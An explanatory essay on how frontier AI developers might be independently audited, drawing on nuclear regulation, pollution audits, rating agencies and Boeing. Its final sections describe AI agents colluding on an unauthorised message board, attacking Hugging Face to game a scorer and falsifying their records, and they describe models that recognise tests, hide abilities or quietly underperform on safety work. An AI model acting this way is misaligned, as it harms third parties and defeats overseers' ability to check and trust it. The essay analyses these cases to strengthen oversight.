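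Nuclear insurance needed a special statute, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor owners buy private insurance and must contribute to a shared fund after a large accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the Act caps the industry's liability at that amount. A similar scheme for AI would help compensate victims, but a cap removes the incentive to prevent damage above it. Insurance also did not replace the nuclear regulator. AIER (2026), a free-market research institute, complains that extensions of the Act have kept federal regulators in charge.

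Existing regulators can examine AI in their own industries, such as models that diagnose patients or approve loans, but none of them is responsible for an agent that escapes from a laboratory's test environment. Disclosure rules cost little and give investors and courts statements to hold a company to, but they reveal only what the developer has noticed and reports honestly. Market pressure works when customers can see the fault, such as a model deleting their files, but they will keep buying a model that deceives them successfully.

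### What happened to nuclear power

Blake Scholl, founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a warning that a regulator can hold back a useful technology. The commission opened in January 1975, and no reactor went from a first application to operation under it until 2023. Even Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that AI should avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" applied to nuclear power (The Decoder).

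The number of orders looks damning at first. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983).

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |

However, utilities had already deferred about half of their nuclear projects in the second half of 1974, citing their finances and lower demand forecasts, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The new commission also inherited its rules and much of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had licensed reactors for two decades. The events of 1975 are therefore weak evidence about the effects of creating a regulator where none existed. It would be fairer to ask how much damage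 nuclear regulation did under both agencies.

The Energy Information Administration studied why utilities had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half of the cancellations, trouble raising money to 44, regulation to 37, and cheaper alternatives to 18. Regulation was never the only reason. Before the 1973 oil embargo, utilities had expected peak demand to grow by about 7 per cent a year, a rate that doubles demand in a decade. By the early 1980s they expected 1.8 to 4.2 per cent a year.

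These counts come mostly from the utilities, and the reasons overlap. For example, a rule that lengthened construction could be counted as a financing problem. Utilities cancelled only about 23,000 megawatts of fossil-fuel plants over the same period, compared with 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Falling demand affected both, so nuclear plants were worse investments for some other reason, probably their high cost and long construction times.

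Nuclear construction costs were rising well before 1975. They rose 15 to 20 per cent in the year to March 1968, though some of the increase affected every kind of power plant (American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*). Among the 48 reactors begun from 1967 onward and finished before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, costs rose by 190 per cent, according to the Cato Institute. After the accident, the commission stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and required new evacuation plans. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for some later plants, while construction times grew from between 40 and 60 months to between 150 and 200.

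In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff tried to separate the causes of rising nuclear costs by comparing nuclear plants with coal plants. Between 1971 and 1978, nuclear construction costs rose 142 per cent after inflation, while coal plant costs rose 68 per cent, partly because of new pollution controls. He attributed most of the nuclear increase to safety requirements that regulators tightened as the number of reactors grew. In *The Economics of Nuclear Power* (1988), Robin Cantor and James Hewlett also found causes in construction. Larger reactors took so much longer to build that they lost their expected savings, and utilities that managed their own projects did better. French costs rose much less than American ones, although France also regulated its reactors.

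Much of the international evidence comes from a study of 349 reactors in seven countries, the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. It uses "overnight" costs, which exclude interest during construction. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object to this omission because interest adds a great deal to the cost of slow projects. At an interest rate 5 percentage points above inflation, it adds about 14 per cent if spending is spread evenly over five years and about 45 per cent if it is spread over fourteen. When a new rule delays a plant, the rule and the interest rate both cause the increase, and no study can cleanly separate their effects.

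So regulation probably explains a large part of the rise in costs and a smaller part of the collapse in orders. That is still a serious charge against it, because utilities burned coal instead and the pollution killed people. Rules that changed while plants were half built seem to have done the most damage. AI developers can revise a test or a monitoring system far more cheaply than a utility can rebuild a containment wall. But many licensing delays arose because the commission's staff were unsure what was safe, and an office asked to approve a model's alignment today would be even less sure.

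### How supporters can reply

The best reply to sceptics who rely on the courts comes from the economics of accidents. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and regulation works better when a company could escape a lawsuit or could not pay for the harm. Both conditions apply to AI developers, who know their models best but whose worst failures may be impossible to prove or too large to compensate. Shavell usually favoured combining liability and regulation. A public examiner would strengthen liability by preserving evidence that victims could later use, so these sceptics have little reason to oppose one.

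The case against a new body is stronger if that body must approve every model, because approval with no time limit could hold up developers' work. Delay is a weaker objection to inspections that run while the developer keeps working. Exemptions can remove most of the burden on start-ups.

Wallsten is right that it is too early to write a pass mark for alignment into law, but lawmakers could already require logs, incident reports and access for examiners, which would help researchers develop better standards. Waiting also carries a risk. Wallsten himself cites an argument by the economist Steven Callander that regulators of a new industry have limited time to act, because the industry gains political power while they learn.

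The strongest objection to a new body is that it could be misused politically, especially after *Trump v. Slaughter*. But refusing to create a regulator offers little protection against such misuse. In June, officials needed only an existing export law to act against Anthropic. A statute with published criteria and quick access to a court would at least give a targeted company grounds to sue.

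## Who pays, chooses and staffs the overseers

Frontier developers pay many of the outsiders who check their models, choose most of them and used to employ some of them. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and OpenAI picked the four organisations in its pilot. Supporters of outside checks disagree about how much these ties matter. If reputation and professional ethics are enough to keep an evaluator honest, the present arrangements mainly need better disclosure. Otherwise, someone other than the developer must choose and pay the evaluator, which probably requires a law.

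### An auditor's calculation

An auditor paid by the developer it audits can lose money by reporting a fault. Suppose the auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from the developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years, for a total of $10 million. If reporting a serious fault would raise the chance of losing the contract by 50 percentage points, reporting it would reduce the auditor's expected profit by $5 million.

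Passing the model anyway is also risky, because the fault may come to light. Suppose the chance of that is 5 per cent, and that exposure would cost the auditor $40 million in fines and lost business. The expected cost of a false pass is then $2 million, so the auditor gains $3 million by lying. In general, a false pass pays when

l × V > p × C,

where V is the value of the client's future work, l is the added chance of losing it after an honest bad report, p is the chance of being caught in a false pass, and C is the cost of being caught.

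If an outside body assigns auditors at random and pays them a fixed fee from a common fund, the developer cannot punish an honest report by hiring another auditor, so l falls to zero. If a second team repeats some audits without warning, p rises. The table's figure of 20 per cent for p with re-checks is an assumption.

| Arrangement | Expected profit a false pass protects | Expected cost of being caught | Net gain from a false pass |
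|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | $5 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| Random assignment and central payment | $0 | $2 million | −$2 million |
| Developer chooses and pays, with re-checks | $5 million | $8 million | −$3 million |
| Random assignment, central payment and re-checks | $0 | $8 million | −$8 million |

In this example, either re-checks or random assignment would make honesty the better choice, but neither is secure on its own. With only re-checks, a client worth twice as much would make lying profitable again. With only random assignment, a bribe of just over $2 million would make lying profitable, and it could take the form of a well-paid job offer. With both, the bribe would have to exceed $8 million.

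An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still fear losing access to their models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that this fear may lead evaluators to soften or avoid critical findings. The risk is greatest for organisations whose work depends on private access. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, seems less exposed. A comment from Redwood on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* describes losing its official relationships with developers as "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

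### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, but regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

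Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed about half the plants in the new system and left the rest in the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

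Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while re-checks found that 59 per cent did. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system made such false reports about 80 per cent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better auditors.

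Plants in the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little if its auditor reported honestly. A few very dirty plants in the old system accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

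They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. Because they introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed, though other evidence in the study suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding.

### A market with about six clients

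Duflo and colleagues believe that every third-party audit market has this conflict of interest, but caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. AI auditors face a similar temptation, so the effect would probably be in the same direction. Its size is much harder to predict, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and about 40 audit firms, while only six developers signed the September accord.

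Auditors have so few potential clients that they can't easily afford to lose one. An auditor that worked equally for all six developers would get about 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat getting 10 or 15 per cent of income from one client as a threat to independence, and suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Central payment would address this problem better than a limit, because the auditor's income would no longer come from the developer.

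Random assignment would also need longer terms for AI auditors. A pollution auditor spent about a day at a plant in each of three seasons, while an AI auditor might need months to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors face high start-up costs. A three-year term might be a reasonable compromise, giving the auditor time to learn the systems but not to grow too close to the developer.

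Re-checks are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again, but no instrument measures alignment, and two competent, honest teams could disagree about a model. At first, re-checkers could confirm that the auditor had run the tests it described and read the logs it cited. Duflo and colleagues mention a stronger method from economic theory, in which a supervisor secretly alters what the inspector is examining and checks whether the inspector reports the change. A supervisor of AI auditors could train a copy of a model to hide a known fault, then see which auditors found it. This would test skill as well as honesty, though a planted fault might be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

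An advantage of the small market is that a supervisor could repeat part of every developer's audit each year instead of sampling one in five. But the Gujarat plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to punish serious violations. Without a similar threat, a more honest AI audit might better inform the public but barely change how developers behave.

### Rating agencies, accountants and Boeing

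Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to judge the securities they were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's had given its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Three well-known agencies dominated the market, and the need to protect their reputations was not enough to keep their ratings reliable.

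Bad forecasts explain some of those ratings, since many people with nothing to gain also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that suggest payment was also a cause. One found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged complex securities more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The other compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

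In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose their agencies. Trahan's November proposal to assign evaluators to AI developers would therefore go further than Congress went with banks after a financial crisis.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) uses Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about how overseers are paid. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services in 2000, so it risked losing more than the audit fee if it reported problems. After the collapse, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight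 Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can fine them, and funded it through compulsory fees on listed companies.

Companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen supported making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. The American system therefore relies much more on re-checking audits than on having an independent party assign the auditors.

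There is fairly good evidence that the inspections help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some of them in countries that barred PCAOB inspectors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. But inspections have not made audits reliable. In 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The inspectors choose many audits that look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

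Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when the company under inspection employs the inspectors. The FAA let Boeing staff certify much of the aircraft on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software reacted to a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

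A 2020 report by the House transportation committee's Democratic staff found that Boeing had about 1,500 employees in its certification unit, while the FAA office overseeing them had about 45. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the certification staff who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. Congress later required the FAA to approve the individuals who do this work and made it illegal for their managers to interfere.

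The crashes show the danger of delegating so much that the regulator can't check the results. They don't show that delegation always fails, since airline safety had long been improving while regulators delegated. Embedded AI evaluators are in a better position than Boeing's staff because another organisation employs them, but they still need a supervisor who can question their work.

### A compulsory pooled fund

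Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the evaluators. In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this at $10 million to $50 million a year per company, so six such companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation. A fund of that size would need a higher rate, or capital spending much higher than in 2025.

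One proposed fund would start through the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own association, and an independent nonprofit would run it. The fund could be set up quickly, but a company that disliked its evaluator could stop contributing. Meta could similarly stop contributing to the trust that funds its Oversight Board.

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory by law. One body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would collect fees into a fund, assign evaluators and pay them. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. A developer could object to an assignment because of a documented conflict of interest or a gap in the evaluator's qualifications, but it could not pick the replacement. The fund would include a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the developers nor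 the original evaluator could veto that work.

The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, with nothing extra for favourable results or for finding more failures, since a bonus for failures found would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be better, but only once a supervisor could measure accuracy, perhaps by planting faults for evaluators to find.

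Evaluators would submit plans for assignments, and a committee would choose among them by competition or rotation. This helps match expertise to the job, which matters more in AI than in measuring smoke emissions. But it gives the committee a lot of discretion, and an evaluator might try to please its members. When several evaluators are qualified, choosing one at random would be harder to manipulate.

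Companies can still influence an overseer funded by compulsory fees. American drug companies have paid fees toward the FDA's reviews since 1992, and they can't choose their reviewer. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, after the FDA negotiates with the industry, and the FDA agreed to decision deadlines in return for the money. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. A law on AI evaluation should therefore set a fee with no expiry date and should not let the companies that pay it negotiate how quickly evaluations are done.

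Insurers, large customers or taxpayers could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues find insurers attractive because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, but some insurers have sought to exclude AI claims from their policies. They recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence, although they wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might do the audits, so they deserve credit for questioning the easiest way of getting paid. On present evidence, a compulsory fund looks like the best choice for frontier developers.

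### Conflict-of-interest rules

A fund would not stop an evaluator from holding shares in the developer or hoping to work there. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published a standard, AEF-1, that covers some of these conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes the standard as having serious gaps.

The standard covers whether evaluators work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they recently left one or have a job offer from one. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors to declare relevant ties from the previous 48 months.

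Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, during which one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks publicly. The assessment's answer to the question about simultaneous employment was still "No", which was accurate but did not capture the conflict of interest. A stricter rule would have removed the evaluator from the project.

Research on other industries suggests where such rules should be strictest. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues (2016) found that credit analysts who later joined a company they rated had given it more generous ratings before they moved. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found mostly the opposite at the SEC, where lawyers who later joined private law firms tended to have pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill. The risk of leniency seems greatest when an evaluator has a particular employer in mind. Evaluators should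 therefore not discuss jobs with a developer while assessing it, or for perhaps a year afterwards.

Staff who leave an overseer for a firm it oversees can also take confidential information with them. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and used their connections to learn which of its audits the inspectors planned to review. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019. Surprise re-checks of AI audits would also fail if a developer or auditor could hire someone who knew the schedule.

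Long bans on moving between developers and auditors would shrink an already small pool of qualified staff. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, but would let a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on an audit that someone else leads. That seems sensible, because a former employee may know where the developer keeps its most revealing records.

Shareholdings need a firmer rule. According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues would apply a ban only to lead auditors and have others disclose their holdings, partly because former employees of private companies often can't sell quickly. AEF-1's stricter rule is better for anyone who can influence a finding, though an engineer with valuable unsold shares could still advise the team without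 deciding anything.

An AI developer can also hold a stake in a competitor's assessor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. A rule against any frontier developer controlling an evaluator would remove the ambiguity in future cases.

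Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, as Sarbanes-Oxley bars auditors from selling many services to the companies they audit. This would miss some commercial ties. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group to help other companies adopt Claude, so Accenture has a reason to want Claude to succeed even if it sells Anthropic no advice. The rule should also cover income that depends on sales of the developer's models.

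### The people who do the evaluating

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. The six people Apollo has assigned to OpenAI would have been about a third of its staff at the time. Judging by these numbers, a legal requirement covering every frontier developer would probably soon lead to a shortage of experienced people, although Fortune (2026) published an argument that a lack of technical talent is not the obstacle to independent verification.

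Many evaluators also share employers, donors and friends with the developers. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities that support evaluators, and how staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage co-founded after working at OpenAI, discloses some of these links. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists current and former employees of frontier companies among its donors and says that no donor provides most of its money.

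These links do not show that any particular finding was biased, and METR has published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Former employees may also be unusually critical of their old company, since some left because they thought it was careless. But public trust depends partly on how the relationships look, and having a charity as an intermediary between an investor and an evaluator may not reassure many people.

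A shared outlook among reviewers could do more harm than favouritism. Suppose two reviewers each miss one serious fault in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a given fault 4 per cent of the time. If they learned the same methods and worry about the same failures, that figure could be close to 20 per cent, and the second review would add little. Kalkar and colleagues call this risk a "monoculture", a term taken from work by the Center for Democracy and Technology.

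Wider membership could reduce it. Accident investigators and forensic accountants know how organisations lose or bury bad news, which few machine-learning researchers have studied. Social scientists can interview staff and judge whether a test resembles real use. Kalkar and colleagues would also include people affected by AI failures and experts in the settings where people use AI, such as schools.

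New members would need security checks and training, and a larger group would take longer to agree. Those who could not interpret technical evidence would have to rely on colleagues who could, many of them from the laboratories. An independent majority on a governing board, as in Thomas's proposal for an SRO, would not solve this problem, because the staff decide what evidence reaches the board. Putting a few outsiders on each investigating team, where they can ask for evidence themselves, would be better than putting them on an advisory panel that sees only the final report.

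Kalkar and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a good way to identify political or ideological conflicts. An administration could use a rule requiring balanced opinions to put sympathetic people on a team. Spending part of a pooled fund on training people from other fields as evaluators would widen the range of views without testing applicants' beliefs. Blind tests with planted faults could then show which new evaluators were good at the work.

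## Whether outsiders can see enough to judge alignment

An evaluator can have secure funding and full legal protection and still know too little to judge a model. The developer holds most of the evidence and may refuse to share it. Even with the evidence, the evaluator may not know what it means, because researchers are still working out how to measure alignment.

The value of a new overseer depends largely on whether the main obstacle is access or interpretation. If it is access, inspection rights would quickly lead to better judgments. If it is interpretation, they would mostly produce better records of what developers did, which is useful but doesn't show that a model is safe. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself, but closing that gap could still leave both with too little understanding to judge alignment.

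### What an evaluator needs to see

Public AI products have filters that block some dangerous requests and answers. Evaluators who test only the product can't tell whether the model behaved well or a filter stopped it from behaving badly, so they need a version without the filters. They also need the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), which may show that the model planned to cheat or noticed that it was in a test. Training records can show how a bad behaviour arose and whether the training rewarded it. Logs of internal use show what agents do with permissions that no customer gets. Staff can explain what the records mean and whether anyone acted on a warning.

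Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that most outside evaluators have tested models remotely before release, without seeing the developer's internal systems. Access can differ between companies even within a single study. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for Britain's AI Security Institute, they could read the full reasoning of three Claude models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

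The table compares the evidence an evaluator needs with what outsiders have received. Several examples come from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

| Evidence | What outsiders have received | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| The model without filters | METR used an unfiltered version of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | Any use of the main model behind the break-in |
| Written reasoning | Souly and colleagues read it for three Claude models | GPT-5's reasoning |
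| Training records | METR is now studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | An explanation of how training led to the break-in |
| Logs of internal use | METR received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work | Direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
| Staff | METR questioned nine OpenAI researchers | The company's internal messages, in OpenAI's November pilot |
| Time | Three weeks at Anthropic in March; six days at OpenAI in the summer | A continuing presence, until METR joined Anthropic in October |

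The March visit suggests that even a little inside access helps. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

Developers can also limit a review by narrowing what they ask reviewers to address. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review how it had tested whether criminals could retrain one of its open-weight models for dangerous uses. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days (METR, 2025). METR made 17 such recommendations, but a recommendation to fix a serious flaw would have been out of scope if the fix took two months.

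Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. A developer could refuse a request only if it gave a specific reason. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have evaluators list the evidence they need in a plan before testing begins, and a separate body would check that each request was proportionate. Evaluators could change the plan later if they recorded why. A plan works well for a narrow test, but an alignment investigator often learns what to ask for only after reading the logs. Access by default therefore seems better for frontier developers.

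### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust each audit. At higher levels, auditors see more, stay longer and rely less on the company's word. Five of the proposal's contributors, including Brundage, work at his auditing institute, AVERI.

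| Level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote use of several versions of one system, plus a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Undisclosed systems; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
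| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to every model and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections, checks on the chips | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

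Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and in ways to protect trade secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, partly because both require a reliable account of what a company's chips have computed. With heavy investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, though they were unsure of both dates.

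The levels apply to whole companies because an accurate test of one model can still give a misleading picture of its developer. An auditor might find that a company's best-known product is well controlled and never learn about a riskier model in its research department. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the break-in mainly to an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, which an AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT would have missed.

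The AAL scale mostly ranks audits by how well they would catch a deceptive company, which is a different problem from catching a deceptive model. Auditors at AAL-2 would look for models that hide their abilities, and auditors at AAL-3 would study models' internal workings. But Brundage and colleagues accept that even an AAL-3 audit could miss unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. An AAL-4 audit might show that a company had told the truth about everything it did without showing whether its model was aligned. An audit report should therefore state separately how confident the auditor is in the company's account and in the model's behaviour.

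### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July and August 2026, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what its agents had done between 26 June and 13 July, and why.

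About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated on an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the hacking exercises OpenAI had given the agents were unintentionally impossible, so the agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also experimented with falsifying their own records, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts.

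METR did not learn all this on its first visit. OpenAI had planned to give the team two days and initially supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice. For the last visit, it provided nearly 1,200 transcripts, which it had chosen with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

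METR then checked whether the collection was complete by trying to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. The results suggested that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other evaluators could use this method to check whether a developer has handed over a convenient selection, though they would still need a complete set of messages to sample from.

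METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. That is roughly $67,000 a day, and the total falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimated for an entire AAL-1 audit. A public overseer would need a large computing budget or a legal right to use the developer's computers. Otherwise it could investigate a large incident only when the developer chose to provide the computing for free.

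METR spent the credits on AI agents because most of the transcripts were extremely long and people could not have read them all in six days. The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. They made errors that METR took some time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent's attempt to change Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

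A competitor's model might have read OpenAI's transcripts with less bias, but OpenAI would have had to share them, and they are confidential. OpenAI could avoid sharing them by running an open-weight model on its own machines, although that model might be less capable.

The largest gaps in METR's evidence concerned causes and future behaviour. The main model ran about 95 per cent of the agents, but METR could not question it or run it again under different conditions. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's systems.

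So METR could describe one failure in detail but could not estimate how likely another was. It still praised OpenAI for sharing so much data and answering questions readily. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an air crash. That access would have helped with the excluded questions, but even crash investigators can't always explain a failure when they can't examine the aircraft.

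### What a clean test result shows

A test shows what a model did in one situation. To predict what it will do elsewhere, an evaluator has to assume that the test resembles real use and that the model does not behave differently because it is being tested.

Even if both assumptions hold, it takes a very large number of tests to rule out rare failures. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share p of its tasks. The chance that an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in n separate tests is

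(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, the chance that an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After 1,000 clean tests, the evaluator can be fairly confident only that the model misbehaves in fewer than 0.3 per cent of tasks. If the developer's agents do a million tasks a day, that allows up to 3,000 failures a day.

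The calculation gets worse if the model can recognise tests. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. O’Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes how some models use it to hide their abilities or to appear safer than they are. Suppose the model recognises a share a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests are informative, so the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 / ((1 − a) × n).

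If a model recognises nine in ten tests, passing 1,000 of them rules out only failure rates above about 3 per cent when it thinks nobody is testing it. The results provide no evidence about that behaviour if it recognises every test.

Evaluators don't know how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but they can look for signs in its reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that speculated in their reasoning about being in a test. Counting these cases gives only a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo expects more capable models to be better at concealing that they recognise a test. Souly and colleagues could not read GPT-5's reasoning, and evaluators in that position can't establish even a minimum.

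Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew a scorer would judge them, and many cheated because of it. In November, OpenAI reported that a model had quietly done poor work on some safety tasks, which suggests that such behaviour can be hard to catch even with full access.

Logs of real work can help because a model is less likely to treat an ordinary job as a test. But an evaluator can't easily make a rare and dangerous opportunity arise in real work, so evaluators need tests as well as logs. They also need to work quickly, because a new model can make their findings obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading laboratories at about two months, while Apollo's assessment at OpenAI will last four months.

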